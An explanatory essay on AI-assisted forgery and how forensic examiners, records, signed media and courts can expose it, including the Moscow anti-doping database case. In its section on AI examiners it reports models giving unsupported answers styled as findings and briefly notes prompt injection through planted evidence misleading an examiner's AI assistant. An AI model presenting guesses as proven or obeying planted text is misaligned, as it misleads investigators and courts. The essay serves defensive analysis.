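People can also run AI models on their own computers, which leaves no record with a provider but may leave traces on the machine. Forensic researchers have started to study these traces. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) analyses those left by three programs for running models locally, and *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent carry out tasks for its user. If a forger used such an agent to alter files, its activity would be another source of second-order traces. In the earlier calculation about corrections, an agent reduces the time each correction takes, but any new traces it leaves raise r, the average number of traces each correction adds. Whether it would help a forger finish the job depends on which effect is larger,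 and nobody has measured either.

Refusals are a less dependable obstacle. In the tests for *Beyond Success Rate*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6 per cent of attempts at the security problems and solved the other 9.4 per cent, so it apparently succeeded whenever it did not refuse. Other models in the same tests seldom refused, including DeepSeek v4 Flash, which solved 86.4 per cent. Plankl and his colleagues likewise found that a commercial image generator blocked sensitive pictures, while another generator did not filter them.

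None of those refusals concerned forged evidence. A request to forge evidence is harder for a model to recognise than a request to break into a computer, because writing a receipt, a letter or a declaration of trust is ordinary office work, and the date may be the only false detail. Even when the model refuses, the request may stay in the account's history, where it could help an investigator.

### The missing comparison

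No published experiment appears to have compared forgers who had AI with forgers who did not. The wider literature is also thin. Okoye, Karim and colleagues reviewed 197 studies published from 2005 to 2024 in *Anti-Forensics Evolution, Platform Coverage, and Mobile Residual Evidence* (2026). They counted a technique as AI-driven only if AI was essential to it, for example to generate a fake, fool a detector or remove signs of editing. They found such techniques only in work on images, audio and video. The other large review from 2026, by Schneider and colleagues, stopped collecting papers in July 2024. Only three of its 123 publications dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI system misjudge them.

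These reviews therefore show what researchers had studied by the end of 2024, before most of the models discussed here existed. Researchers looked at media first because generators produced media first, so the lack of studies on computer records does not mean that AI is no use for altering them. The Plankl study appeared in 2026, after the period both reviews cover.

A direct trial is possible but laborious. In the 2020 student experiment, examiners missed 20 per cent of the forgeries. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent would require about 80 forgeries made with AI and 80 made without it. The 2020 forgers took more than 15 hours each, so at that pace the forging alone would take nearly 2,500 hours. If AI tripled the miss rate to 60 per cent, about 23 forgeries of each kind would be enough, roughly twice the number that the 2020 students made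 in all. The trial would also need careful handling, because a detailed account of which forgeries passed could serve as advice to forgers. Schneider and colleagues found that only four of the publications they reviewed discussed ethics explicitly.

In a trial comparing unskilled forgers with and without AI, examiners should judge each forgery twice, first from the item alone and then alongside the device and other people's records. If AI helps mainly with making the item, the forgers who used it should do much better in the first judgement but only slightly better in the second. A large improvement in both would mean that AI also helps forgers make the item consistent with the device and records, as people who expect the skill barrier to fall predict.

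## Records a forger cannot reach

If researchers ran such a trial, some checks should catch forgers who use AI about as often as those who don't, because passing these checks requires access to someone else's records or a secret key, and AI advice provides neither.

A forger might get access in other ways. An employee can alter a company's records, and some AI models now solve most of the problems in certain computer security tests. But to make a forged receipt match the bank's books, the forger would have to commit a second, riskier crime against an organisation that keeps its own backups and logs.

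### Copies and company records

The other party's copy is often the easiest independent record to find. When two people exchange messages, each phone keeps a copy, and a forger normally controls only one phone. If the copies differ, somebody has probably changed at least one, but the difference does not show which. A third record may settle that, and it is often one that a company made in the ordinary course of business before the dispute.

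| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The other party's copy of a message or contract | Whether the two copies agree | Which copy changed, if they differ |
| A bank's record of a payment | The amount, the date and the accounts | What the payment was for |
| A telephone company's call log | Which numbers were connected, when and for how long | Who spoke and what they said |
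| A cloud provider's stored file and its log | What an account held, and when the file arrived | Who was using the account, and whether the file was already false |

These records are better for checking the circumstances of a story than its content. Suppose a woman presents a recording of a threat and says her former partner made it by telephone on a particular evening. If the telephone company logged no call between them, she has a lot to explain. If it logged a four-minute call, the log is consistent with a genuine recording, but also with a fake made by someone who knew about the call.

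Company records can also help an honest party by proving that a document existed by a certain date. If McGoey really had typed his second declaration of trust in March 2004 and emailed it to a lawyer, a dated copy on the lawyer's mail server could have proved that the document existed then, though not that he meant to create a trust.

### Signed email

A digital signature uses two linked keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the data. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature and the data match. Changing one letter of the data makes the check fail, and in practice nobody can compute a valid new signature without the private key.

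Many mail providers sign outgoing messages using a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The sender's mail server computes a hash of the text, signs it together with details such as the sender's address and the date, and attaches the signature to the message. The provider publishes the public key so that the recipient's server can check the signature. If an employee later rewrites his saved copy of an email from his employer, the check on that copy fails. Knowing how the standard works does not help him, because he does not have the provider's private key.

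A valid signature proves that a server acting for the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, signed that text and those details. It does not prove who typed the email or whether its contents are true. It also proves little when the party relying on the email runs the sending server, because that party holds the private key and can sign anything.

A failed or missing signature is only weak evidence of forgery. Mailing lists often add a line to messages, which breaks the signature, and some senders never sign. Providers also replace their keys and may stop publishing the old ones, so an examiner may be unable to check an email from years ago unless somebody kept the key. A printout or screenshot of an email has no signature to check.

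### The Moscow laboratory

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's December 2020 award in *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* concerns people with full control of a computer system who altered its data while someone outside held an earlier copy. Neale and colleagues use the case as their example of tampering aimed at a legal process.

In 2016 Richard McLaren, investigating for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), reported that the Moscow anti-doping laboratory had recorded Russian athletes' positive tests as negative on official orders. WADA wanted the laboratory's database and the raw test data behind it. According to WADA (2021), the Russian authorities refused for years to hand them over because they had sealed the data for a criminal investigation.

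In October 2017 a whistle-blower gave WADA an extract of the database covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* dates the copy to 3 September 2015. WADA announced on 10 November 2017 that it was confident it had the database, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA meets with International Federations*. Whoever altered the original a year later could therefore easily have known that a copy existed.

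In September 2018 WADA readmitted RUSADA, the Russian national anti-doping agency, on condition that it obtained authentic data for WADA by the end of the year. A technical team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but could not agree terms of access. The same day, somebody set the database system's clock back to 2015 and deleted at least 450 backups. WADA's experts copied the data, more than 23 terabytes, between 10 and 17 January 2019, and deletions continued while they were there.

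WADA could use a hash taken when its team received the data to answer an accusation that it had tampered with them, but the data were already false by then. A hash of the database from 2015 would not have helped much either, because every legitimate new entry changes the hash. Investigators could read the earlier data in the whistle-blower's full copy.

The most striking differences were in messages laboratory staff had sent each other through the database. Three messages differed between the two versions, ten appeared only in the 2019 version, and 25 only in the earlier copy. One message from July 2013 originally read, in translation, "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the 2019 version, the same entry had a different sender and recipient and described a scheme to make athletes' samples look dirty and collect bonuses from them. WADA says the planted messages supported a Russian claim that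 Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, had run a private extortion scheme. Rodchenkov had publicly alleged that the state was behind the doping.

RUSADA's forensic expert, Mr Wang, argued that nobody could verify that the copy was genuine or properly preserved. WADA had also withheld some of the files to protect a confidential witness. These were reasonable objections, since an independent record needs authentication like any other evidence, and a whistle-blower may have reasons to falsify one.

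The arbitrators answered them by starting with the Moscow data alone. The identification numbers of the three altered messages did not follow the order of their dates. WADA's experts had also recovered deleted records from the Moscow system, and traces of the original messages in those records matched the whistle-blower's copy. The panel concluded that somebody had changed the three messages, and only then relied on the copy for the 35 that appeared in just one version. When WADA's lawyer asked Wang for even a theoretical explanation of how the matching records could have got into the Moscow system if the copy was not genuine, Wang eventually replied, "I don't have any explanation."

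The forgers' mistakes therefore helped to authenticate the copy. Better-informed forgers might have kept the numbering in order and left no trace of the original messages. That could have made the copy easier to dispute, because the arbitrators would have had to choose between an official database and a copy of disputed origin. But the forgers still could not have changed the copy, and the arbitrators would have known that WADA had held it since 2017, before the alterations began.

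Ordinary facts also contradicted the Russian explanations. The system administrator, Mr Mochalov, admitted in writing that he had changed the clock and deleted files and log entries, but called this routine work. RUSADA said he was too ill to testify, so nobody could cross-examine him. Russian experts had said he deleted the backups to free space, yet the disk was about 93 per cent empty. On 8 January somebody tried to reset the clock to the correct date but confused the day with the month and set it to 1 August.

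In October 2019 the Russian sports ministry sent WADA another drive, which supposedly held old backups containing the disputed messages. WADA's experts concluded that somebody had altered the drive's contents in the days before delivery, and RUSADA did not rely on it.

The panel restricted Russian sport for two years, half the period that WADA wanted. RUSADA (2021) called the panel's assessment of the facts "flawed and one-sided" but did not challenge the award. The copy was an extract from the database and did not include all the raw measurements, so it could not restore everything. The panel accepted that nobody will ever know how many athletes or officials escaped detection because of the deletions.

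A record that is independent in one dispute may not be in another. In an ordinary doping hearing, the laboratory's database would be the independent record for checking an athlete's story. In this case the Investigative Committee, a Russian police agency, controlled the laboratory, and the panel found evidence that the government was involved at high levels.

### Traces left on phones

A phone holds records that even its owner cannot easily reach, because the operating system keeps each app's data separate and protects its own logs. Okoye and colleagues gathered 18 studies in which researchers had wiped, hidden or falsified data on a phone and then found traces left behind. They counted 93 such traces and concluded that tampering on phones tends to displace evidence instead of erasing it. For example, a deleted message may survive in a database journal, and a deleted picture as a thumbnail.

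Of the 93 traces, 48 were in apps' private storage, 27 in operating system areas, five in shared storage and 13 in backups or cloud storage. Only the last group, 14 per cent, might have been outside the phone. The other 80 were on a device that a forger may hold, so a forger who knew more could reach some of them, at least if they could get past the phone's protections.

The count of 93 traces does not measure how often tampering fails, because the researchers found 27 studies that tested tampering on phones and left out nine that reported no measurable traces. In those nine, the tampering may have left no traces, or the search for them may not have been thorough enough. Of the 93 traces, 84 came from Android phones and only nine from iPhones.

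Most of the evidence also concerns wiping and hiding data. When Okoye and colleagues matched tampering methods to the places where traces survived, only 15 of the 59 matches involved the family of methods that includes falsifying data. Investigators recovering deleted messages still have good reason to search these places, but the studies are a poor guide to how often a planted message would be exposed.

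### Signed photographs

Some cameras now sign a photograph as they take it. Sony, Nikon and Google have used an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) that lets a file carry a signed record of its origin and later edits. Apple introduced its own design, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how Apple's version works. He has campaigned for such features for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Each camera sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. When a user switches on the special mode, the sensor signs the raw picture data together with the earliest time it could have captured them. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and a later timestamp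 sets the latest time the picture could have been taken.

The result is a signed "digital negative". If the user chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check that the sensor and phone belong together, process the data into a viewable picture and add Apple's signature. The user can edit the ordinary version of the photograph, but anything removed from it remains visible in the reference version.

A valid signature of this kind is strong evidence that an Apple sensor recorded this pattern of light between two times. It does not prove that the scene was real, because people can stage a scene or photograph a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected that someone could photograph a screen. Gregory notes that the technical paper does not specify whether Apple's fraud checks look for this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can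 check that the subject was three-dimensional, but a staged scene is three-dimensional too.

Apple also designed the system so that a signature does not identify the photographer. That protects someone filming an abusive police force, but in a lawsuit the question is often who took a picture and where. The negative could help because it is tied to one phone. After development, however, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the user recovers it.

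Nikon launched its C2PA signing service for the Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw eight days later. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, the electronic documents used to verify each camera's key. But the available checking tools did not test for revocation by default, so they still accepted the picture. They rejected it when Horshack made them test for revocation.

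Revocation also hurt honest photographers. Nikon told its customers that pictures signed before the suspension could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A court relying on such a signature needs to know whether the manufacturer has since revoked it and whether the verification software checked for that.

Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-made image that a checking service accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the C2PA scheme's highest security rating. Signed photographs are more vulnerable than signed emails because the forger may own the device that holds the signing key. A camera's owner can experiment on it for months, while a bank's customer has no physical access to the bank's computers. Once someone publishes instructions for exploiting a flaw, others need only follow them, so better-informed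 forgers can weaken this check but not a bank's records.

Signed photographs are likely to remain rare in court for some time. Apple's feature is on one recent line of phones, and users have to switch it on. Sony's covers still images but not video as of December 2026, and Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* describes a paid licence and a limited list of compatible cameras. Nikon aimed its service mainly at media organisations and creators. None of these features helps with voice recordings, or with photographs taken before the features existed.

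While signed photographs are rare, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. Suppose, for illustration, that ten photographs in 1,000 are forged and that no forgery carries a valid signature. If one genuine photograph in 100 is signed, an unsigned photograph is still only about 1 per cent likely to be forged. If 95 in 100 are signed, the figure rises to about 17 per cent. Even then, about five in six unsigned photographs would be genuine, many of them presumably taken on older or cheaper phones.

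### Disputes with no second record

A screenshot of a conversation is only a picture of text. The other person's phone might contradict it, but that person may have lost the phone, replaced it or set the messages to disappear. The other speaker in a private recording may have only a memory of the conversation to set against it. If a couple live together, location data may place both of them at home on the evening of an alleged threat whether or not anyone made it.

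For some forged papers, there is a plausible reason why nobody else has a copy. McGoey's were drawn up without a lawyer, so nobody would expect a lawyer to have copies. If he had never borrowed against the cottage or filled in a tax statement about it, the typeface would have mattered much more.

Even when an outside record once existed, the holder may have deleted it. US Bank Secrecy Act regulations generally require banks to keep covered records for five years, and the Federal Communications Commission set a minimum of 18 months for telephone companies' toll call records. Family and inheritance disputes often concern much older events. Companies also tend to refuse requests for other people's records, so a party may need a court order.

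Each of these steps reduces the protection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a contradictory outside record exists for nine forgeries in ten, that the holder still has it in 60 per cent of those cases, and that the opposing party obtains it and compares it with the forgery in half of the cases that remain. The record then exposes only 27 per cent of forgeries. AI advice would not directly change any of these figures, but it could lower the first by helping the forger choose a story that leaves fewer outside records.

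The cost of checking evidence against outside records depends on the dispute. In the Moscow laboratory case, WADA filed 12 forensic reports from its own investigators and from experts at the University of Lausanne, and the evidence and submissions ran to more than 48,000 pages. A tenant disputing a landlord's screenshot may need only one message thread from one provider. But the tenant still has to know that the thread exists, ask for it before the provider deletes it, and find someone who can explain it to a judge.

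## Whether examiners can keep up

Experts who can explain a message thread to a judge are scarce and often expensive. The Forensic Capability Network, a national police body, reports in its *National Forensic Strategic Threat & Risk Assessment (ForSTRA) 2026* (2026) that about 40 per cent of police digital forensics posts in England and Wales are vacant, against an industry benchmark of 1.9 per cent. About 26,000 devices are waiting for examination. Waiting times have risen by 32 per cent, although national investment over the past decade went mainly to digital forensics. Some heads of police units say that, for the first time, they cannot afford to send work to outside firms.

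### The queue and the bill

The backlog seems to have stayed about the same size for years. In 2022 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found more than 25,000 devices waiting to be examined (*An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations*). The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026) put the backlog at over 20,000 and reported that it had not shrunk in years, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*.

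These totals are too rough to show a trend, because the 43 forces may start counting at different stages, and a phone may reach a forensic unit weeks or months after an officer seizes it. Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for the police chiefs, explained this in oral evidence published as the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025). The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told the same inquiry that the government did not know how much forces spend on forensics or how long the delays are.

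Most of these devices are presumably waiting for someone to extract messages, pictures or location data, not to check for tampering, which takes much longer. The students in the 2018 experiment needed an average of 680 minutes to expose a forged disk. At that pace, checking 26,000 devices would take about 295,000 hours, or a year's work for some 180 people. Experienced examiners would be faster, but police units still have to choose which devices to check this way.

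Regulation also takes up examiners' time. Before a police unit uses a forensic tool on casework, it has to validate the tool by testing that it does what its maker promises. The Forensic Capability Network estimates that digital units spend about 4,500 working days a year on validation, roughly the time of 20 full-time staff, at a cost of more than £1.4 million. Meir told the Lords that accreditation can cause difficulty when new phones, tools and techniques appear. Courts have good reason to want tested tools, but a forger can use a new AI model the day it is released.

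Forensic laboratories can reduce their backlogs. In August 2026 Forensic Magazine's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* reported that the state's laboratory was examining phones as they arrived, after waits of several months. By 18 June it had assigned every phone case, and none dated from before March. The laboratory credited more staff and a better workflow. Arkansas is a small state and the announcement concerned routine phone work, but the result suggests that money and management can remove much of the delay.

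Public laboratories mostly serve criminal investigations. In a private dispute, the parties pay. Kellner (2025), in *The End of Reality?*, puts the price of a digital forensic expert at anything from a few hundred dollars for some hourly advice to several thousand dollars for a project, and more in high-profile cases. For a party deciding whether to hire one, the examination is worth its price only if

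chance that it changes the result × amount at stake > cost of the examination

To be worth the cost, a $4,000 examination in a dispute over $10,000 needs a better than 40 per cent chance of changing the result. In a dispute over $1 million, a 0.4 per cent chance is enough. A party who can recover the cost from the loser has more reason to take the risk, but still has to pay up front. Most people who receive a suspicious screenshot in a small claim would therefore be sensible not to hire an examiner, even if they are fairly sure the screenshot is fake.

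The calculation doesn't work for family disputes, where the stake may be a child's home and many parents have no lawyer. Kellner imagines a photograph of bruises in such a case and asks who would pay to analyse it. Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* warns that courts may admit fakes that nobody has tested because the opposing party couldn't afford to. In criminal cases, Rebecca Delfino, the law professor who warned the US rules committee about AI, told Kellner that the state should pay when it wants to prove that its own footage is genuine, though she was not sure that it would. A member of Doughty Street Chambers, a group of London barristers, told the Lords committee that defendants have less and less access to forensic experts compared with the prosecution.

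### Research that examiners cannot use

Examiners who do have time to look for tampering get little help from their software. The 27 published techniques that Neale counted in 2023 had no public implementations, and Neale and colleagues add that none had been built into common forensic toolkits such as EnCase and X-Ways. Some may have been added since.

Most of the techniques rely on deduction from a formal model of the computer. Somebody has to build that model by hand, and the deduction is impractical for real machines. Examiners therefore fall back on curiosity and experience, which Neale and colleagues say can be effective but isn't systematic.

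They propose a more modest method. They describe mathematically what a computer's records look like before and after someone destroys part of them, and derive features that an examiner could look for. Their running example is an electronic door lock that keeps a log and a database. Registering a new user changes both files, so a user who appears in only one of them needs an explanation. They tried the method on two brief case studies and then extended it to other kinds of tampering. It gives examiners a better idea of what to look for, but it is still far from being an automated feature of forensic software.

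### Deepfake detectors and unaided viewers

Detection software is easier to find for images, audio and video. A deepfake detector is usually a program trained on many genuine and AI-made examples, and it gives a new file a score. Developers have often reported excellent results on standard test collections, but detectors have done much worse on fakes in circulation.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. They scored detectors by the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Compared with earlier tests, the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial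 detectors and open-source detectors further trained on the new material did better, but none matched human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since 2024, so the exact scores are out of date. Detectors will probably still do worse on circulating material than in laboratory tests, because the causes of the drop remain.

One reason detectors can fall behind is that they learn to recognize traces left by the generators in their training examples, such as a faint regular pattern in the fine grain of a picture. A new generator built differently may leave another pattern or none, so a detector may pass its output as genuine until developers get examples from the new generator and retrain the detector.

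Compression also makes forgeries harder to detect. Messaging apps and social networks shrink files by discarding detail that people hardly notice but that detectors often rely on. Compression also adds distortions that can make a genuine file look manipulated. Once a recording has passed through several phones, as court exhibits often have, it is therefore harder to identify as either genuine or forged than the original file.

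Unaided people do little better than chance. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants and found that people judged correctly about 55.5 per cent of the time, with a margin of error that included 50 per cent. People did best on audio, at 62 per cent, and worst on text, at 52 per cent. In a 2023 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, more than 1,000 people in Britain watched five videos after a warning that one was a deepfake, and 21.6 per cent identified it. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

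*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) surveyed 59 people who work in or around digital forensics, 46 of them in the United Kingdom. Only 13 felt confident that they could detect a deepfake, and 42 said their employer had given them no guidance. On AI detectors, 14 of 51 respondents thought them unreliable, nine found them reasonably effective, and the rest were somewhere in between or hadn't used them. The survey measured opinion, not skill. The respondents volunteered, 17 were lecturers or other academics, and most of those who answered the question had never handled a case that required analysing a deepfake. Their low confidence may therefore partly reflect how rarely they have had to try.

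Some examiners use a method that depends less on knowing which program made an image or video. Longreads (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, checks whether the shadows, lighting and geometry in a scene are physically consistent, and describes him applying this test to a recent video from Iran. He began with photographs that combined people from different pictures. A shadow has to match its light source whichever program drew it, so the test doesn't go out of date with each new model, although better generators may make fewer such errors. The test takes an expert's time, though, and it can't help with a voice recording.

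A detector's score is also hard to use in court because its error rate may not be well established. When US judges decide whether to admit expert testimony, they consider, among other things, whether the method has a known error rate. *86% fake*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that AI tools don't always meet that standard. An error rate measured on last year's fakes is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on a fake made with this year's generator. A high score is a good reason to ask for the original file, but a low score doesn't make that check unnecessary.

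### Which record to believe

When an examiner has a whole device, several records of the same event may disagree, and the examiner must decide which to trust. Vanini and colleagues offer a way to make that judgement explicit. They list seven things that affect how hard a record is to alter:

- whether an ordinary user can see the record at all
- whether the user has permission to change it
- whether the machine has software that could edit it
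- whether there are signs that someone used such software
- whether the record is encrypted, and who has the key
- how difficult its format is to edit
- how its contents are organised, which affects whether someone could automate the changes

The examiner scores each factor from 1, for little concern about tampering, to 3, for the most. Vanini and colleagues warn against adding up the scores, because nobody knows how much each factor matters compared with the others. A 3 for visibility is not equivalent to a 3 for permission. The scores are meant to show where a record is weak and to let others challenge the examiner's reasoning.

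The main example is connecting a USB stick to a Windows computer, which leaves traces in several places. Some of these traces were easier to alter than examiners often assume. If two traces give different times and nothing else settles which is right, the examiner should prefer the one that is harder to alter. Difficulty also depends on the machine, and several of the same records were much harder to alter on a company computer whose user had no administrator rights.

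Scoring takes time and a good knowledge of the system, so the researchers suggest keeping it for points that could decide a case, such as two conflicting dates. They designed the simple three-point scale for ordinary cases, not for highly skilled attackers. AI assistants probably weaken some of the seven protections more than others. A difficult format protects a record less if an assistant can explain it, but a missing permission or a key that someone else holds remains an obstacle. Scores that assume the forger lacks knowledge may therefore need revising sooner than the rest.

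### An investigator's order of work

Much of what exposes forgeries requires no laboratory. The order of the checks matters because some become impossible with time and some are far cheaper than others.

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because people replace phones, computers overwrite their logs and companies delete old records, and later analysis can't recover most of what is lost. Before deciding whether anything is suspicious, an investigator or lawyer can ask everyone concerned to keep what they have, then copy the most important items and compute their hashes. Kellner advises lawyers to settle their lists of exhibits earlier than they do now and to ask the court to require the same of their opponents. A party who first hears a recording on the day of the testimony has no time to check it.

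The next step is to ask for the original file and the device that made it, because a forwarded video or a screenshot lacks most of the information that could confirm or contradict it. A missing original does not prove forgery, since people do lose phones innocently, but the copy should then carry less weight. The reason given for the original's absence may be checkable, as it was when Andrea Rossbach said that a cracked screen had prevented a screenshot.

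Investigators can also check records that neither party controls, such as those held by a bank or telephone company. Requesting them may cost less than a forensic examination and settle more questions, provided the investigator first works out what the records could contradict.

It makes sense to compare everything in detail only after that, ideally on a single timeline. A phone and its own cloud backup will usually agree because one is a copy of the other, so they are closer to one source than to two. When sources conflict, the examiner has to consider innocent causes, such as a wrong clock, more patiently than the student who wrongly rejected a genuine disk in 2018.

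Finally, the examiner should report how strong the findings are and what evidence was missing. "I found no signs of tampering" means much less when the examiner had one compressed file than when she had the phone, its backup and the recipient's copy. A careful report also distinguishes an unreliable item from a forged one, as Craig Wright's expert, Simon Placks, did with the journal article that had the odd footer. Courts can weigh a graded opinion alongside other evidence, but a bare verdict of "real" or "fake" hides the doubt from the people deciding the case.

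### AI on the examiner's side

According to Computer Weekly, the Lords committee thought AI could help analyse huge volumes of data but that current models struggled to meet criminal justice standards. Results from late 2026 support both views.

In October the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), that one of its internal models had solved an old puzzle about where some numbers used in cryptography came from. Widely used American standards for digital signatures depend on mathematical curves, which a public procedure derives from starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining their origin, and some people suspected that it had picked them to give itself a backdoor. An agency employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, which people had spent years trying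 to guess.

The model took less than half an hour to find a different answer. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock. That makes a secret weakness much less plausible, because the numbers were not specially chosen. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

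Examiners do similar work when they ask how and when someone produced a file. Here the AI recovered a fact about decades-old data that a witness had misremembered. But the puzzle allowed an unusually clean test, because a generator of this kind always produces the same numbers from the same clock reading. Anyone can check whether those numbers match the published seeds without trusting the model. A disputed voice recording or typed declaration of trust rarely allows such a test.

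*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) shows the danger where no such test exists. The study used logs of AI agents doing errands at a simulated bank, such as reading a bill and paying it. For each payment, the agent could cite its source by a code like "in-3", and a separate table recorded which document each code meant. The researchers gave two models the logs, with or without this table, and asked which earlier record the agent had cited.

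In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer without the table, and the only justified reply was that the evidence was insufficient. The results for those 28 cases were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: gave an unsupported answer | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported answers that happened to be right | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: gave a correct, supported answer | 24 | 21 |

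Sonnet's 26 guesses were right 85 per cent of the time, but no record proved them, and a court needs to know which record proves a finding. A test that marked only the answers would have made Sonnet look like a competent examiner. Sonnet also presented its guesses in the same form as its findings, so a reader could not have told which four were wrong. Asking both models would not have solved the problem, because they gave the same unsupported answer 11 times across the 64 cases.

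The study is small, no human investigators took part, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which might have made them more cautious if left on. Still, a simple program that only matched text and looked up codes got every case right, including those where the correct response was to decline. For questions that exact matching can settle, Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the links between records and checking the model's finding against them.

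That suggests a sensible division of labour. A model can read far more than an examiner has time for and propose contradictions, and the examiner or a conventional program can then check each one against the record. Checking a short list takes much less time than searching a whole disk. But Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that planted material can mislead an examiner's AI assistant, so the examiner cannot simply accept the list or treat an empty one as proof that nothing was forged.

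AI may make the greatest difference to people who would never have hired an examiner. Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real* imagines a profession of "reality notaries" by 2030, who verify photographs, emails and contracts for clients. Until such people exist and are affordable, an AI assistant can at least do the first screening. An assistant that could have told McGoey when Microsoft released Cambria could also have told his creditors, and they could have asked about every feature of the page after he had committed himself to it. The answer would not be expert evidence, but it is easy to verify and costs almost nothing. A tenant cannot justify a $4,000 examination in a $10,000 dispute on a hunch, but probably can after finding that the lease uses a font released after its date.

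## What courts would have to change

A tenant who finds that her lease uses a font released after the date on the lease still has to persuade a court to act on the discovery. In American federal courts, and in the many state courts with similar rules, the landlord can normally get the lease into evidence just by swearing that he printed it and watched her sign it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the lease genuine, so a judge who thinks it is a forgery must normally still let the jury see it.

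### Who decides whether an item is genuine

Judges apply a stricter test to most other questions of admissibility than to authenticity. Under Rule 104(a), the judge personally decides which answer is more likely than not to be correct (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, May 2026). A judge who thought a recording had a 30 per cent chance of being genuine would exclude it under that test, but under Rule 901 the jury will hear it if a reasonable juror could find it genuine.

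A pending change to Rule 104 would not close that gap. It would write the more-likely-than-not test into the rule, but the test would apply only where the rules do not provide otherwise, and Rule 901 sets a different standard. The public can comment on the change until 15 February 2027, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026).

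Once the judge has admitted an item, the jury decides whether it is genuine. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University argue that this division of work "rests on an unstated premise" that judges, jurors and lawyers can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). The experiments in which viewers did little better than chance are strong evidence against that premise.

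Rebecca Delfino wants judges to decide authenticity instead of juries. She told Law360 that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". Judges are probably no better than jurors at recognizing a fake by sight or sound, so the change would help only because a judge can order a party to produce the original file, hear an expert before the trial and give written reasons that an appeal court can review. But when one judge decides, one person's error is enough to get authenticity wrong, and the judges in the Sledgehammer trial convicted officers despite anachronisms that the prosecution did not contest.

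### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has drafted a rule for deepfakes but has not proposed it. According to UIC Law Library, the committee considered a draft Rule 901(c), covering "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", on 8 November 2024. The 2026 draft is narrower. Under it, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it did. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A challenger would normally have to give notice before the trial.

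The second step would greatly change current practice. Today, a witness who recognises the voice on a recording satisfies Rule 901. Under the draft note, this would not ordinarily be enough once a challenger had made the first showing, because an honest witness can be fooled. The rule would also apply to items that now need no witness, such as newspapers.

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, revised the draft in a memo of 15 September. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight facts that Capra suggested could support a challenge, including a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself. The drafters therefore expect challengers to rely mainly on a file's history, as forensic researchers do.

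The draft applies only to fabrication by generative AI, so Gerald McGoey's typed trust declarations would still have faced only the ordinary low standard, however strong the evidence against them. It also would not help a challenger who can prove that a recording is false but not what made it. The committee is considering whether to cover all AI, but that would still not cover pages typed by hand.

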